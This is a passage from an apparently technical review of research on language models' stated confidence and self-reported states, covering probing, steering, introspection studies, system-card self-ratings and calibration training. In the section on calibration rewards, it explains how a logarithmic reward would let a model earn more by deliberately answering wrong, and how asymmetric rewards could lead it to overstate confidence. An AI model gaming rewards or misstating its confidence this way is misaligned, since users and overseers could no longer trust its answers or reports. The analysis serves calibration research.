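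But these results may add little to what the model's answers already show. If one probe predicts accuracy well and another predicts stated confidence well, the two probes' scores will be about as weakly related as accuracy and stated confidence are. The results also don't show whether the model uses its accuracy signal when it rates itself, because Miao and Ungar steered only the confidence direction.

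### Solving and rating in one prompt

Miao and Ungar also calculated directions more simply, by subtracting the average hidden state for low confidence from the average for high confidence, and likewise for accuracy. The cosine between these two directions reached +0.26 at layer 21 with the prompt that asks only for a rating, and −0.63 at layer 15 with a prompt that asks the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem. Both values are far outside the range for random directions. The +0.26 result shows that directions found another way can be aligned even when the cosine between two probes is near zero.

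Miao and Ungar call the reversal the reasoning contamination effect and suggest that working on a hard problem inflates the model's confidence, but their experiment does not establish this. The combined prompt, as printed, asks for the rating before the solution, and they took the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written either. The reversal must therefore come from the prompt, not from any reasoning the model wrote. The two prompts also end with different words, which could affect the hidden state at that position.

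### Steering confidence towards a probe's estimate

To find a direction for steering, Miao and Ungar used 11 versions of the rating prompt. One told the model that it was extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities, and another left this out. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state for ratings below 25 from the average for ratings above 75, then averaged the differences over questions. The table shows the average stated confidence on mathematics problems, in percent, when they added this direction at different strengths.

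| Model | Strength −0.75 | No steering | Strength +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23.1 | 64.7 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2 | 45.3 | 85.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3 | 66.0 | 92.5 |

A direction found on mathematics problems also changed stated confidence on general knowledge questions. On one set of these questions, the same range of steering strengths moved Llama's stated confidence from 3.6% to 76.2%, but Qwen's only from 58.3% to 68.8%. Directions found in base models also changed the stated confidence of versions trained to follow instructions.

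The direction clearly controls the stated confidence, but it may not represent the model's own doubt. Each comparison keeps the question fixed and varies the instructions, so the direction could reflect how the model follows an instruction to sound cautious. The changes were also large. At a strength of 0.75, the added vector is three quarters as long as a typical hidden state, compared with 6% or 15% in Kumaran and colleagues' main steering experiments.

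Miao and Ungar then combined the probe and the steering in a two-stage method. The first stage uses the probe to estimate the model's accuracy on a question and recalibrates the estimate using labelled examples. The second stage chooses the steering strength that should make the model state the recalibrated estimate as its confidence. If the estimate is 40%, and a strength of −0.4 produced an average confidence of 40% on earlier questions, the method uses −0.4. The model rates its confidence 50 times, in a separate run from solving the problem, and the method reports the average.

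| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.024 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 0.159 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 0.167 | 0.035 |

The paper describes the fall in ECE as four- to sevenfold, but the figures in its table give a range of 3.4- to 10.6-fold. The improvement shows that steering can make a model state a number chosen in advance. The information about accuracy comes from the probe, so anyone who has the probe could report its estimate directly, without the 50 extra runs. The paper does not compare steering with that estimate, or with stated confidence recalibrated using the same labels.

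Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, compared steering with recalibration, using a different steering method on two models with 3 billion parameters. In all four tests, recalibrating by fitting a simple curve to labelled confidence ratings gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the best steering. On one set of questions, the ECE was 0.016 with recalibration and 0.103 with steering. The researchers present steering as evidence about how overconfidence arises, not as the best way to correct it.

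### Whether the two accounts conflict

Kumaran and colleagues asked for the model's confidence after it had answered, whereas Miao and Ungar asked beforehand, when the model had no answer to evaluate. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares confidence before and after answering. In nearly all its tests, confidence after answering was better calibrated and predicted correctness better. The difference was usually modest and largest for mathematics.

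The two accounts are therefore compatible. A model can evaluate its answer and store the result, as Kumaran and colleagues found, while its rating leaves out much of the accuracy information that a probe can read. The accounts would conflict only if the stored evaluation turned out to be an estimate of accuracy and Miao and Ungar's conclusion also held after the model had answered.

To settle this, a researcher could fit two probes to the same hidden states at the line break, one for correctness and one for stated confidence, and measure how well their scores correlate on new questions. The decisive step would be to steer along the correctness direction. If the stated confidence changed, the model would be using at least some of its information about accuracy. If the stated confidence stayed the same but the probe could still predict correctness, the failure that Miao and Ungar describe would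 extend to confidence in a finished answer.

### A real self-evaluation that is a poor guide to accuracy

Kumaran's follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, examines what the stored evaluation predicts. Eight models, including the closed models GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate run, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or abstain. Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, questions and prompt.

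Stated confidence could show the same gap if it were simply an imperfect estimate of accuracy. If a model abstained whenever its estimate fell below 50%, the estimate would predict every choice to abstain or answer, even if it predicted correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the four models that did not reason before answering, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49). This suggests that stated confidence partly measures the model's readiness to stand by an answer, whether or not the answer is right. The test assumes that token probabilities capture most of the information about correctness in stated confidence.

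In Gemma 4 31B, a probe just after the answer predicted whether the model would later choose to abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, even though the model had not yet seen that option. A probe for correctness at the same position reached only 0.66. Some difference is expected because the choice is the model's own output, while correctness depends on facts outside the model. The two probes' directions had a cosine of −0.01, which is as uninformative here as in Miao and Ungar's study.

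If stated confidence were the sum of an accuracy estimate and an independent readiness to commit, and readiness had three times the variance, the accuracy estimate would account for only a quarter of the variance in stated confidence. The model would still evaluate its answer, store the result and retrieve it later. Steering, patching and swapping would work just as well, because they show where the number comes from, not how closely it tracks whether the answer is correct.

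Zhao and colleagues give a direct example in Qwen2.5-3B. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model answered "architect", but the correct answer was "politician". The researchers edited the conversation so that the model appeared to have given a different answer, then measured how strongly it preferred high confidence ratings to low ones. The table shows the average change in this preference over many such questions.

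| Answer put in place of the model's own | Example | Change in preference for high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Right answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 |

The model's confidence fell by about the same amount whether the new answer was right, wrong or absurd, so in these cases it was confident in its own answer rather than the true one. Zhao and colleagues traced the effect to a small set of components, mostly in middle and late layers, using a method similar to the one Feldhus and colleagues applied to judges. But they had selected questions on which the right answer sharply reduced confidence and set aside those on which it raised confidence, where a different set of components was responsible. Because of this selection, the experiment does not show how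 often a model's confidence is unaffected by whether an answer is correct.

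## Whether asking for a number changes the state being measured

Researchers can check a confidence rating against whether the answer is right, but they have nothing outside the model to check a happiness rating of 7 out of 9 against. They can only compare it with a probe, and the result depends on when they read the probe. A happiness probe measures how far the hidden state leans towards the text a model produces when told to be happy rather than sad, so it is not evidence that the model feels anything.

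In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell (2026) compared a model's ratings with probes read just before the model was asked for each rating. In 40 conversations with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters, ratings of happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity had Spearman correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 with the matching probes. Steering along a probe's direction also moved the rating as expected. A larger study by Martorell and Bianchi (2026) found that the rating mostly follows a state that appears only after the question is asked.

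### The same token with and without the question

The larger study covers eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters: three Llama models, four Gemma 3 models and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each had 100 conversations of ten turns, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. Sixty topics were everyday, such as planning a move, and 40 were meant to bring out one of the states, such as boredom.

After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation, added a question to the copy, such as "could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?", and recorded the rating as a digit-probability score. The original conversation continued without the question or the rating. This produced 32,000 ratings.

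To build each probe, they had the model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions under two opposite instructions, for example to be sad and to be happy, and found the direction that separated the two sets of hidden states. To check the probes, they steered replies towards each end of a probe and asked another model which reply sounded happier, more interested and so on. It chose correctly in 63–97% of pairs, depending on the model and concept.

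Adding a question cannot change the hidden states of earlier tokens, because attention only looks back. It can change the state from which the model answers. To measure this change, the researchers compared three readings:

| Reading | Where the probe is applied |
|---|---|
| Before the question | Average over the model's last reply |
| After the question | Token that opens the answer to the rating question |
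| After the real next message | Token that opens the next reply in the original conversation |

The second and third readings use the same token after different messages. In the conversation about moving, for instance, the copy continues with the question about happiness, while the original continues with a message about sentimental items. The difference between the two readings is the effect of asking for a rating instead of continuing the conversation.

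### How far the question moves the probe

The median shift across the 32 combinations of model and concept was 3.1 standard deviations, where the standard deviation is the usual spread after a real message. Asking how long the last reply was had almost the same effect. The table gives the shifts in these units, averaged over the eight models.

| Concept | After a question about that state | After a question about length |
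|---|---|---|
| Happiness | −2.81 | −2.85 |
| Interest | −5.27 | −5.23 |
| Focus | −1.10 | −1.44 |
| Impulsivity | +2.96 | +2.74 |

On average, the questions moved the models towards the sad, bored, distracted and impulsive ends of the probes, but the focus score rose in the three larger Gemma models.

A neutral question has the same effect on the probe as a question about feelings, so asking about feelings does not cause the shift. Asking for a bare number may cause it, because the token that opens a reply carries information about the reply to come, and a single digit can express little cheerfulness or interest. All six questions in the study asked for a number, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that format from the effect of being asked to rate something.

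Researchers can't correct for the rating question by adding the same amount back to every score, because the question also changes which turns score high and which score low. Readings at the token that opens a reply correlated with those from the next turn at 0.41 to 0.58 on average, depending on the concept. When the researchers replaced the earlier reading with the one taken after the rating question, the correlations fell to between 0.00 and 0.17. The question also reduced the spread of the scores, typically to about a fifth of its original size.

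### Which reading the rating follows

Across all 32 combinations, the matching probe explained an average of 1.0% of the rating's variance before the question and 8.4% after it. Among only the combinations with a positive and significant association (13 before the question and 19 after), the averages were 2.0% and 13.6%, but selecting significant results inflates both. The probe therefore leaves most of the variation in the ratings unexplained at either point.

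A reading at the token that opened the earlier reply did about as badly as the average over the reply, so the difference does not come from comparing a single token with an average. The link between the probe reading and the rating also depends on which question comes before the reading. The researchers measured how many standard deviations the rating rose for each standard deviation of the probe. For happiness, the rise was 0.33 when they took the reading after the happiness question, but only 0.07 when they took it after the question about length.

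The researchers also asked how happy, interested, focused or impulsive the model had felt while writing its last reply, because the earlier reading describes that reply, whereas the original question was about how the model felt when asked. This raised the association with the earlier reading by at most 0.05, and the association never exceeded 0.11.

Ratings and probe readings often moved in opposite directions over a conversation. Between the first turn and the tenth, the average happiness rating rose by 0.70 points while the probe reading moved 0.63 standard deviations towards sadness. Interest and focus showed the same pattern. Anyone tracking only the ratings would have concluded that the models were becoming happier and more engaged.

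It is unclear why the first study found such a strong link with the state before the question. It pooled all turns, so a shared trend could have raised the correlations, but they were already between 0.26 and 0.65 at the first turn. In the larger study, the average first-turn correlation across models and concepts was 0.13. That study used different probes and different conversations, and either change could be responsible.

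### Steering before and after the question

Steering moved the rating significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations and in the opposite direction in two. The average rating difference between steering towards one end and steering towards the other was 2.1 points for happiness and about one point for each of the other concepts.

In these tests, the researchers steered the whole text, including the question. In Llama 3B, they also steered the parts separately. The table shows the change in the rating, in points.

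| Concept | Whole text | Before the question | From the question on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

Steering before the question shifted the probe's reading of the last reply by 9 to 16 times its normal standard deviation, but only the focus rating changed much. The model made almost no use of the shift when rating the other three concepts, even though it could still attend to the earlier hidden states. By contrast, stated confidence in Gemma 3 27B depends partly on an evaluation the model stores before the request for a rating.

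Some of the steering effect is not specific to the concept. In Llama 3B, steering along the probe's direction changed the rating more than steering along any of 20 random directions for interest, focus and impulsivity, but not for happiness. In Llama 1B, it did so only for happiness.

The ratings are not very specific to their own concepts either. Even after the question, a rating was most strongly associated with its own concept's probe in only 9 of 32 combinations, and assigning probes to concepts at random would give about 8. In Llama 3B, for example, the focus rating rose by 0.67 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in the happiness probe, compared with 0.03 for the focus probe.

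The ratings of different concepts were also more correlated with each other than the probes were. Happiness and focus ratings had an average correlation of 0.42, while the matching probes had correlations of −0.05 before the question and 0.16 after it. One possible explanation is that models tend to give higher numbers in some conversations than in others, whatever the question is about.

### Recording where and when the state was read

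In Llama 3.1 8B, the association between the model's rating of its interest and the probe reading was 0.11 when the probe was read before the question and 0.88 when it was read after. Researchers could therefore conclude from the same model, conversations and ratings either that the model can barely report its state or that it reports it very well. Any comparison between written numbers and hidden states needs to specify the token and layer at which the hidden state was read, and whether the model had already been asked for a number.

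The high figure may also be partly circular. At the token that opens the answer, the model is already preparing a digit, so a state that is about to produce an 8 on a happiness question may score as happy for that reason alone. The probe would then be detecting the rating, not a state that the rating describes. Steering from the question onwards does not rule out this possibility, because it also applies to this token. A useful test would be to ask how *sad* the model is. If high sadness ratings still went with high happiness scores, the probe would be responding to the size of the digit.

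The study used one template for all its questions, compressed the models to 4 bits per parameter and allowed no reasoning before the rating. A model that first wrote about the conversation might draw more on its earlier state or infer a plausible rating from the text. The association between the rating and the state before the question remained weak even in the 27-billion-parameter model.

### Reporting a state that is still active

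If a question displaces a state, keeping the state in place while the model answers might make it easier to report. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) tested this on three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. While a model worked on a neutral task, Ferrara added to its hidden states a direction that earlier research had linked to descriptions of pain. The model then had to say what had changed, choosing from pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing.

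In the main experiment, Ferrara applied the direction during the task and the model's answer but not during the later question. The models almost never named pain, although a probe at the start of the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy. Ferrara then kept the direction active during the question and the report as well. At about the strength used in the earlier research, the models still named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. Such failures therefore cannot be fully explained by the question displacing the state.

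Two of Ferrara's controls would be useful for numerical ratings. In one, the model saw its own altered words without the added direction, which shows how much it could infer from the text alone. In the other, the steered model judged the emotional tone of a neutral passage by someone else. At higher steering strengths, it named pain about as often for that passage as it did when describing itself. Happiness ratings could have the same problem, because a model steered towards happiness might rate anything as happier.

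### Whether a model knows its own probabilities best

The probability a model gives to a text is an internal quantity with a definite true value, so the model's report of it can be checked. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested whether models can report these probabilities. They used 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, and no probes.

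In the first experiment, each model saw pairs of sentences that differed slightly, with only one of each pair grammatical. The researchers measured its preference in two ways:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

prompted preference = log P("1") − log P("2")

The direct preference compares how likely the model is to produce each sentence. The prompted preference comes from asking the model about grammaticality, such as which sentence is better English, and comparing the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". For questions that showed both sentences, the researchers averaged over the two orders. Because they used probabilities rather than the written choice, rounding cannot explain a mismatch between the two preferences.

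A model's prompted preferences could predict its direct ones simply because both reflect ordinary knowledge of English. Song and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's prompted preferences predicted its own probabilities better than they predicted the probabilities of a very similar model, such as a copy of OLMo 2 trained from a different random starting point. If model A's answers predict model B's probabilities as well as they predict A's, they are not evidence that A has special access to its own probabilities.

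They found no such advantage. The correlation between prompted and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. It was higher for similar pairs of models, but comparing a model with itself did not raise it beyond what that similarity would predict. A second experiment, in which models chose the more likely next word, gave the same result, even for random sequences of words with no correct answer.

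The models were accurate by both methods, so they could understand the questions. But with correlations this low, a small advantage would be hard to detect, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger closed models might do better. Their comparison would also work for ratings of happiness or focus. If another model read the same conversation and predicted the rating just as well, the rating could come from the text rather than from access to an internal state.

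### Self-ratings in system cards

AI companies now publish self-ratings from much larger models. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model has a mildly positive view of its circumstances, based partly on its ratings of its own sentiment in automated interviews. These ratings were similar to those of other recent models and highly consistent across repeated interviews. Anthropic's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers both self-reports and emotion probes.

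Consistency is weak evidence that a rating tracks anything. In Martorell's first study, the Llama model wrote the same impulsivity rating in all 40 conversations at each of the first eight turns, while the probe's reading varied between conversations. Probe readings can depend on how the interview begins. In Claude Mythos 5, probe readings showed more joy and tranquillity, and less sadness and fear, when the question came with an introduction from Anthropic's model welfare team.

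The results from small open models may not carry over to these systems, and an interview about a model's circumstances covers more than its state at one moment. Mythos 5.1 most often raised doubts about the validity of its self-reports, noting that it might answer positively only because of its training. Repeating the interview cannot settle this, because the same training would affect every repetition.

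## Training a model to state what its hidden state encodes

Most people use language models through services that return only text, so they can't read a probe or steer the hidden state. A company that holds the model's weights can train a probe beforehand, use its scores as examples of the confidence the model should state, and fine-tune the model on those examples. Users then get a better confidence estimate in the text.

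### Probe-guided self-distillation

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, call this method probe-guided self-distillation, because the model learns from its own responses with new confidence numbers. They mainly studied Qwen3-14B, which reasons about a question, then gives an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100. The method has four steps:

1. **Train a probe.** The model answered about 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and another language model marked the answers. The researchers fitted a linear classifier to the hidden state just before the answer, at layer 24 of 40, to predict whether the answer would be right.
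2. **Write the target statements.** They sampled 20 responses to each of 15,000 questions and replaced each stated confidence with the probe's score. One response named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The probe gave this answer about 66%, so they changed 85 to 66, both in the reasoning and at the end.
3. **Remove contradictions.** A response that says "definitely" next to a confidence of 35 would teach the model to contradict itself. A third language model checked whether the wording fitted the new number, and the researchers kept at most one response per question.
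4. **Fine-tune the model.** They trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of these responses, giving the final confidence number three times the normal weight.

The correct city was Glasgow, but the researchers left York in place. The training changes how confident the model sounds but does not correct its answers. The probe only supplies numbers for the training text, whereas the probe loss that Yuchi and colleagues used for number comparisons also acted on the hidden states.

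### Results on familiar and new questions

The researchers tested the model on new TriviaQA questions and on three other sets of factual questions that were not used to train the probe or the model. ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA and from 0.542 to 0.113 on the other sets.

They compared this with two ways of recalibrating the original stated confidence, and with a classifier that used visible features such as the length of the reasoning. They also fine-tuned models on other labels, including the share of the model's sampled answers to a question that were right and how often the model gave the same answer. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains the model's probabilities for the possible confidence numbers directly on whether each answer was right.

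| Source of confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.825 | 0.715 |
| Isotonic recalibration | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.825 | 0.714 |
| Logistic recalibration | 0.047 | 0.294 | 0.825 | 0.715 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.251 | 0.695 | 0.636 | 0.586 |
| Visible features | 0.042 | 0.332 | 0.858 | 0.697 |
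| Fine-tuning on share of right answers | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuning on answer frequency | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.876 | 0.753 |
| *ConfTuner* | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.913 | 0.815 |
| Fine-tuning on probe scores | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.928 | 0.783 |
| Fine-tuning on each question's average probe score | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.930 | 0.785 |
| Probe on the original model | 0.014 | 0.062 | 0.948 | 0.795 |

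On TriviaQA, isotonic recalibration had a lower ECE than fine-tuning on the probe's scores for individual responses, and it takes far less compute. It did much worse on the other sets. The original model answered 73% of TriviaQA questions correctly but only 26% of the others, so a correction fitted to TriviaQA left its confidence much too high on the other sets.

ConfTuner, the closest competitor, used no probe. Its AUROC on the other sets was higher than that of the model fine-tuned on probe scores, and its Brier score was lower (0.136 compared with 0.147), although the researchers ran it only once. A model can therefore learn much of the same skill from labels that mark answers as right or wrong. However, ConfTuner trains only the final number. When a response also stated a confidence within its reasoning, that number differed from the final one by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared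 with 0.1% after fine-tuning on probe scores.

The model's accuracy on factual questions rose from 72.9% to 74.9% on TriviaQA and from 25.8% to 27.9% on the other sets. The same training with the original confidence numbers produced the same gain, so the gain came from starting with the base model. When the researchers started from the original model instead, accuracy stayed at 72.9% and 25.8%, while ECE still fell to 0.031 and 0.135.

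On mathematics problems, the fine-tuned model was right 90.4% of the time. The original model was right 94.4% of the time, counting only the 70% of its responses that had a readable confidence. A model trained without the new numbers was right 89.7% of the time, so the new numbers don't explain the lower score.

### Why less accurate labels worked better

The probe mainly detects which questions the model can answer. Its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers to the same question was only 0.650. This explains why labelling every response with the question's average probe score worked slightly better than labelling each response with its own score.

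Training on the share of right answers produced a less well-calibrated model than training on the average probe score, even though the share seems a better label for this purpose. With ten samples per question, the share's typical error as an estimate of the model's true accuracy was 0.077, compared with 0.187 for the average probe score.

To find out why, Xi and colleagues swapped the values of the two kinds of label while keeping their order. ECE on the other sets was 0.145 for labels with the probe's order and the sampled accuracies' values, compared with 0.233 for labels with the sampled accuracies' order and the probe's values. The probe's order therefore mattered more than its values.

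The researchers suggest that a model can learn the probe's ranking because it comes from information in the hidden state. Sampled accuracy also reflects differences that the hidden state does not encode, which a model could only memorise question by question. Consistent with this, models reproduced training labels based on the probe more closely than those based on sampled accuracy. But a linear probe's scores might be easier to learn just because they vary more smoothly from one question to the next.

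### Hidden states before and after solving

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* tries to get an estimate similar to the confidence a model states at the end of a response, but before the model starts answering. The paper covers five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

The method first trains a probe on the hidden state after the model has answered and received a request for its confidence. It then trains a second predictor to reproduce this probe's score from the hidden state before the model answers. If t is the first probe's score and c is the second predictor's, the quantity to minimise is

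loss = Σ (cᵢ − tᵢ)²

The table shows average AUROCs for predicting whether an answer will be right. The "before" probe learned directly from right and wrong labels.

| Questions | Probe before solving | Distilled predictor | Probe after solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

Distillation can give the predictor better targets than right-or-wrong labels, though it cannot add information to the earlier hidden state. A lucky guess and a well-known fact both get the label "right", but the later probe may score the guess 0.4 and the fact 0.95.

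In the paper, distilled predictors trained on 25 examples also had a lower ECE than ordinary probes trained on 25 labels. This comparison gives distillation an advantage, because the probe that supplied its targets was trained on the full training set.

This method leaves the language model unchanged, and the improved number comes from a separate predictor rather than the model's text, so users of a text-only service would still depend on the provider to run the predictor. The method uses less computation than estimating confidence after solving, which took 2.2 to 2.5 times as much. The predictors worked on new datasets of the same kind but gave no consistent improvement when they were transferred between facts, logic and mathematics.

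### A pre-registered failure and its repair

Fine-tuning can also fail completely. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to improve the stated confidence of Gemma 3 4B. He pre-registered the study, filing the method and success criteria before collecting the evaluation data. The training targets came from repeated sampling rather than a probe. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the target confidence ran from 5% if no answer was right to 95% if all ten were.

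The plan kept only questions on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training it on wrong answers. This removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets. Most of the remaining 1,107 had a target of 95%, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95%.

| | Before training | Planned version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 |
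| Accuracy | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| Answers at or near top confidence | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% |

After the planned version failed its criteria, Cacioli put the 893 questions back and kept the other settings the same. In the repaired version, the model separated right answers from wrong ones much better, while a control with shuffled targets had an AUROC of 0.501. Accuracy fell by almost the same amount in both versions, so the wrong answers in the second training set probably did not cause the drop.

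The repaired model almost always stated one of two confidence values. It stated 5% on 494 test questions and was right on 22.3% of them, and 95% on 498 and was right on 77.1%. Its confidence was therefore informative but still badly calibrated, with these figures implying an ECE of about 0.18.

A fix found after a failure is weaker evidence because a researcher who has seen the results can keep changing the method until something works. If a useless change has a 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one of ten independent useless changes passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Cacioli reports only one change, had a clear reason for it, and got a gain so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. But he chose the change after seeing the first result on the same test questions, and used one model and one training run. He calls the result exploratory and says it needs replication.

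### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can train stated confidence without a probe or target numbers. The model tries many responses, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the stated confidence has no effect on it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an alternative by Damani and colleagues, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

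reward = y − (q − y)²

The second part is the Brier score of a single answer. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p² − (q − p)²

As with the Brier score alone, the model scores highest on average when it states p as its confidence, so this is a proper scoring rule. A model with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.49 on average if it states 70% and 0.40 if it states 100%. The p² term also rewards the model for choosing answers that are more likely to be right.

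Some other proper scoring rules would undermine that second incentive. Suppose the reward were y plus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would earn 0, so the model would get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose. Under RLCR, the honest answer earns 0.25 on average. *Rewarding Doubt* nevertheless uses a reward based on the logarithmic rule and reports better calibration, including on tasks outside the training set.

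*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) points out that RLCR gives a reward of 0 to any answer with a confidence of zero, whether the answer is right or wrong. To fix this, the paper proposes a reward of at least 1 for every right answer and at most 0 for every wrong answer.

A proper rule also guarantees honest confidence only if the model reaches the maximum reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) analyses a family of rewards that are highest when confidence equals accuracy but penalise overstatement less than understatement. A model trained on such a reward could end up overstating its confidence if it falls short of the maximum.

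Xi and colleagues tried a reward like RLCR's on Qwen3-14B before turning to fine-tuning. Over 437 training steps, the average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. They had tuned the method only lightly, so this result does not show that rewards work worse than fine-tuning. The reward may have failed because the model almost never stated low confidence, which left few low numbers to reinforce. Cacioli's first training set also had few low numbers.

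### Using a signal or learning a new rule

After successful training, the model may be using the signal that the probe reads, or it may have learned a rule that links kinds of question to numbers, such as 20 for minor footballers and 95 for capital cities. Either would give good calibration on questions similar to those in training, but the rule could fail when the subject changes or when the model learns new facts.

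The probe-guided method does not settle whether the fine-tuned model uses the signal that the probe detects or has only learned to imitate the probe's scores. Xi and colleagues read the probe from the original model but fine-tuned the base model, so their explanation assumes that the two models share the relevant representation. The fine-tuned model also copies the probe's mistakes. On multiple-choice questions where it gave the same wrong answer in every order of the options, it stated an average confidence of 69%, close to the probe's 67% on the original model's equivalent cases. The fine-tuned model would make such mistakes whether it used the signal or imitated the scores.

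**Unfamiliar domains.** Xi and colleagues trained their model only on trivia, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.872 on mathematics problems, compared with 0.718 for a model trained the same way without the probe's numbers. This is evidence against the model having learned only a narrow rule about trivia topics, which should be of little use in mathematics. But it might have learned to respond to signs of difficulty in its own reasoning, such as hesitation, which would also work in mathematics.

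Researchers could test whether a model's stated confidence depends on what it knows by teaching it new facts, without mentioning confidence, and then asking about them. Its confidence should rise on those questions if it depends on knowledge, and stay the same if the model follows a fixed rule about the wording of questions. Researchers could also use questions that only one of two similar models can answer, as Ashuach and colleagues did for probes, and check whether each model's confidence follows its own knowledge.

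Steering along the correctness direction, the test suggested earlier for ordinary models, would also be the most direct test of whether a trained model uses the probe's signal. If it does, this steering should change the model's confidence more than steering along random directions does, and more than the same steering did before training. Kumaran and colleagues' steering did not test this, because their direction came from confidence ratings. For a model like Xi and colleagues', researchers would first have to find the correctness direction again, because training may have moved it.

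Cacioli's follow-up, *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), comes closest to such a test. It used probe scores as training targets for eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In models with up to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence recovered 91–115% of the probe's discrimination. At 70 billion, training in two stages closed 66% of the gap, but only when Cacioli read the probabilities of the confidence tokens. Many text-only services do not show these probabilities.

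Cacioli then patched hidden states at the position where the model states its confidence. Patching there changed the stated confidence in both directions, with effects of 91% and 89%, while patching in the middle of the question had no effect beyond chance. He interprets this as a repaired route from the model's correctness signal to its stated number. The experiment locates the trained confidence at that position, but a newly learned rule would also have to deliver its result there. To distinguish the two explanations, he would have to change the correctness signal earlier in the model and see whether the stated number changes too.

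## Comparing models by their stated numbers and reporting the result

Fine-tuning can change a model's stated confidence while its accuracy stays the same, as it did when Xi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B. Two models can also encode equally good information and state different numbers. One model may write better answers than another because it encodes better information, because it turns the same information into digits more reliably, or because the prompt suits it better, and a ranking by written answers doesn't separate these causes.

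### Seven models in two orders

The number comparisons by Yuchi and colleagues show how far two rankings of the same models can differ. Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

| Model | Written accuracy (%) | Rank | Probe accuracy (%) | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 1 | 98.9 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 2 | 97.4 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 3 | 95.6 | 5 | 4 |
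| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1 | 4 | 94.8 | 6 | 4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4 | 5 | 93.5 | 7 | 4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 6 | 98.4 | 2 | 16 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 7 | 96.4 | 4 | 9 |

Written accuracy spans 20 points and probe accuracy about 5. Llama-2-7B is second from last in writing and second from first by probe. The squared differences add up to 38, so the Spearman correlation between the two orders is

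ρ = 1 − 6 × 38 / (7 × 48) = 1 − 228/336 = 0.32

With only seven models, this correlation is too uncertain to show whether the two rankings are related. Unrelated rankings would give a correlation at least this far from zero about half the time, and the correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level.

Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B account for 25 of the 38. The other five models are in the same order by both measures. Dropping two models after seeing the results is risky, but these were the two that almost always named the second number, which is a separate reason to distrust their written scores. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how they responded to a prompt with one worked example.

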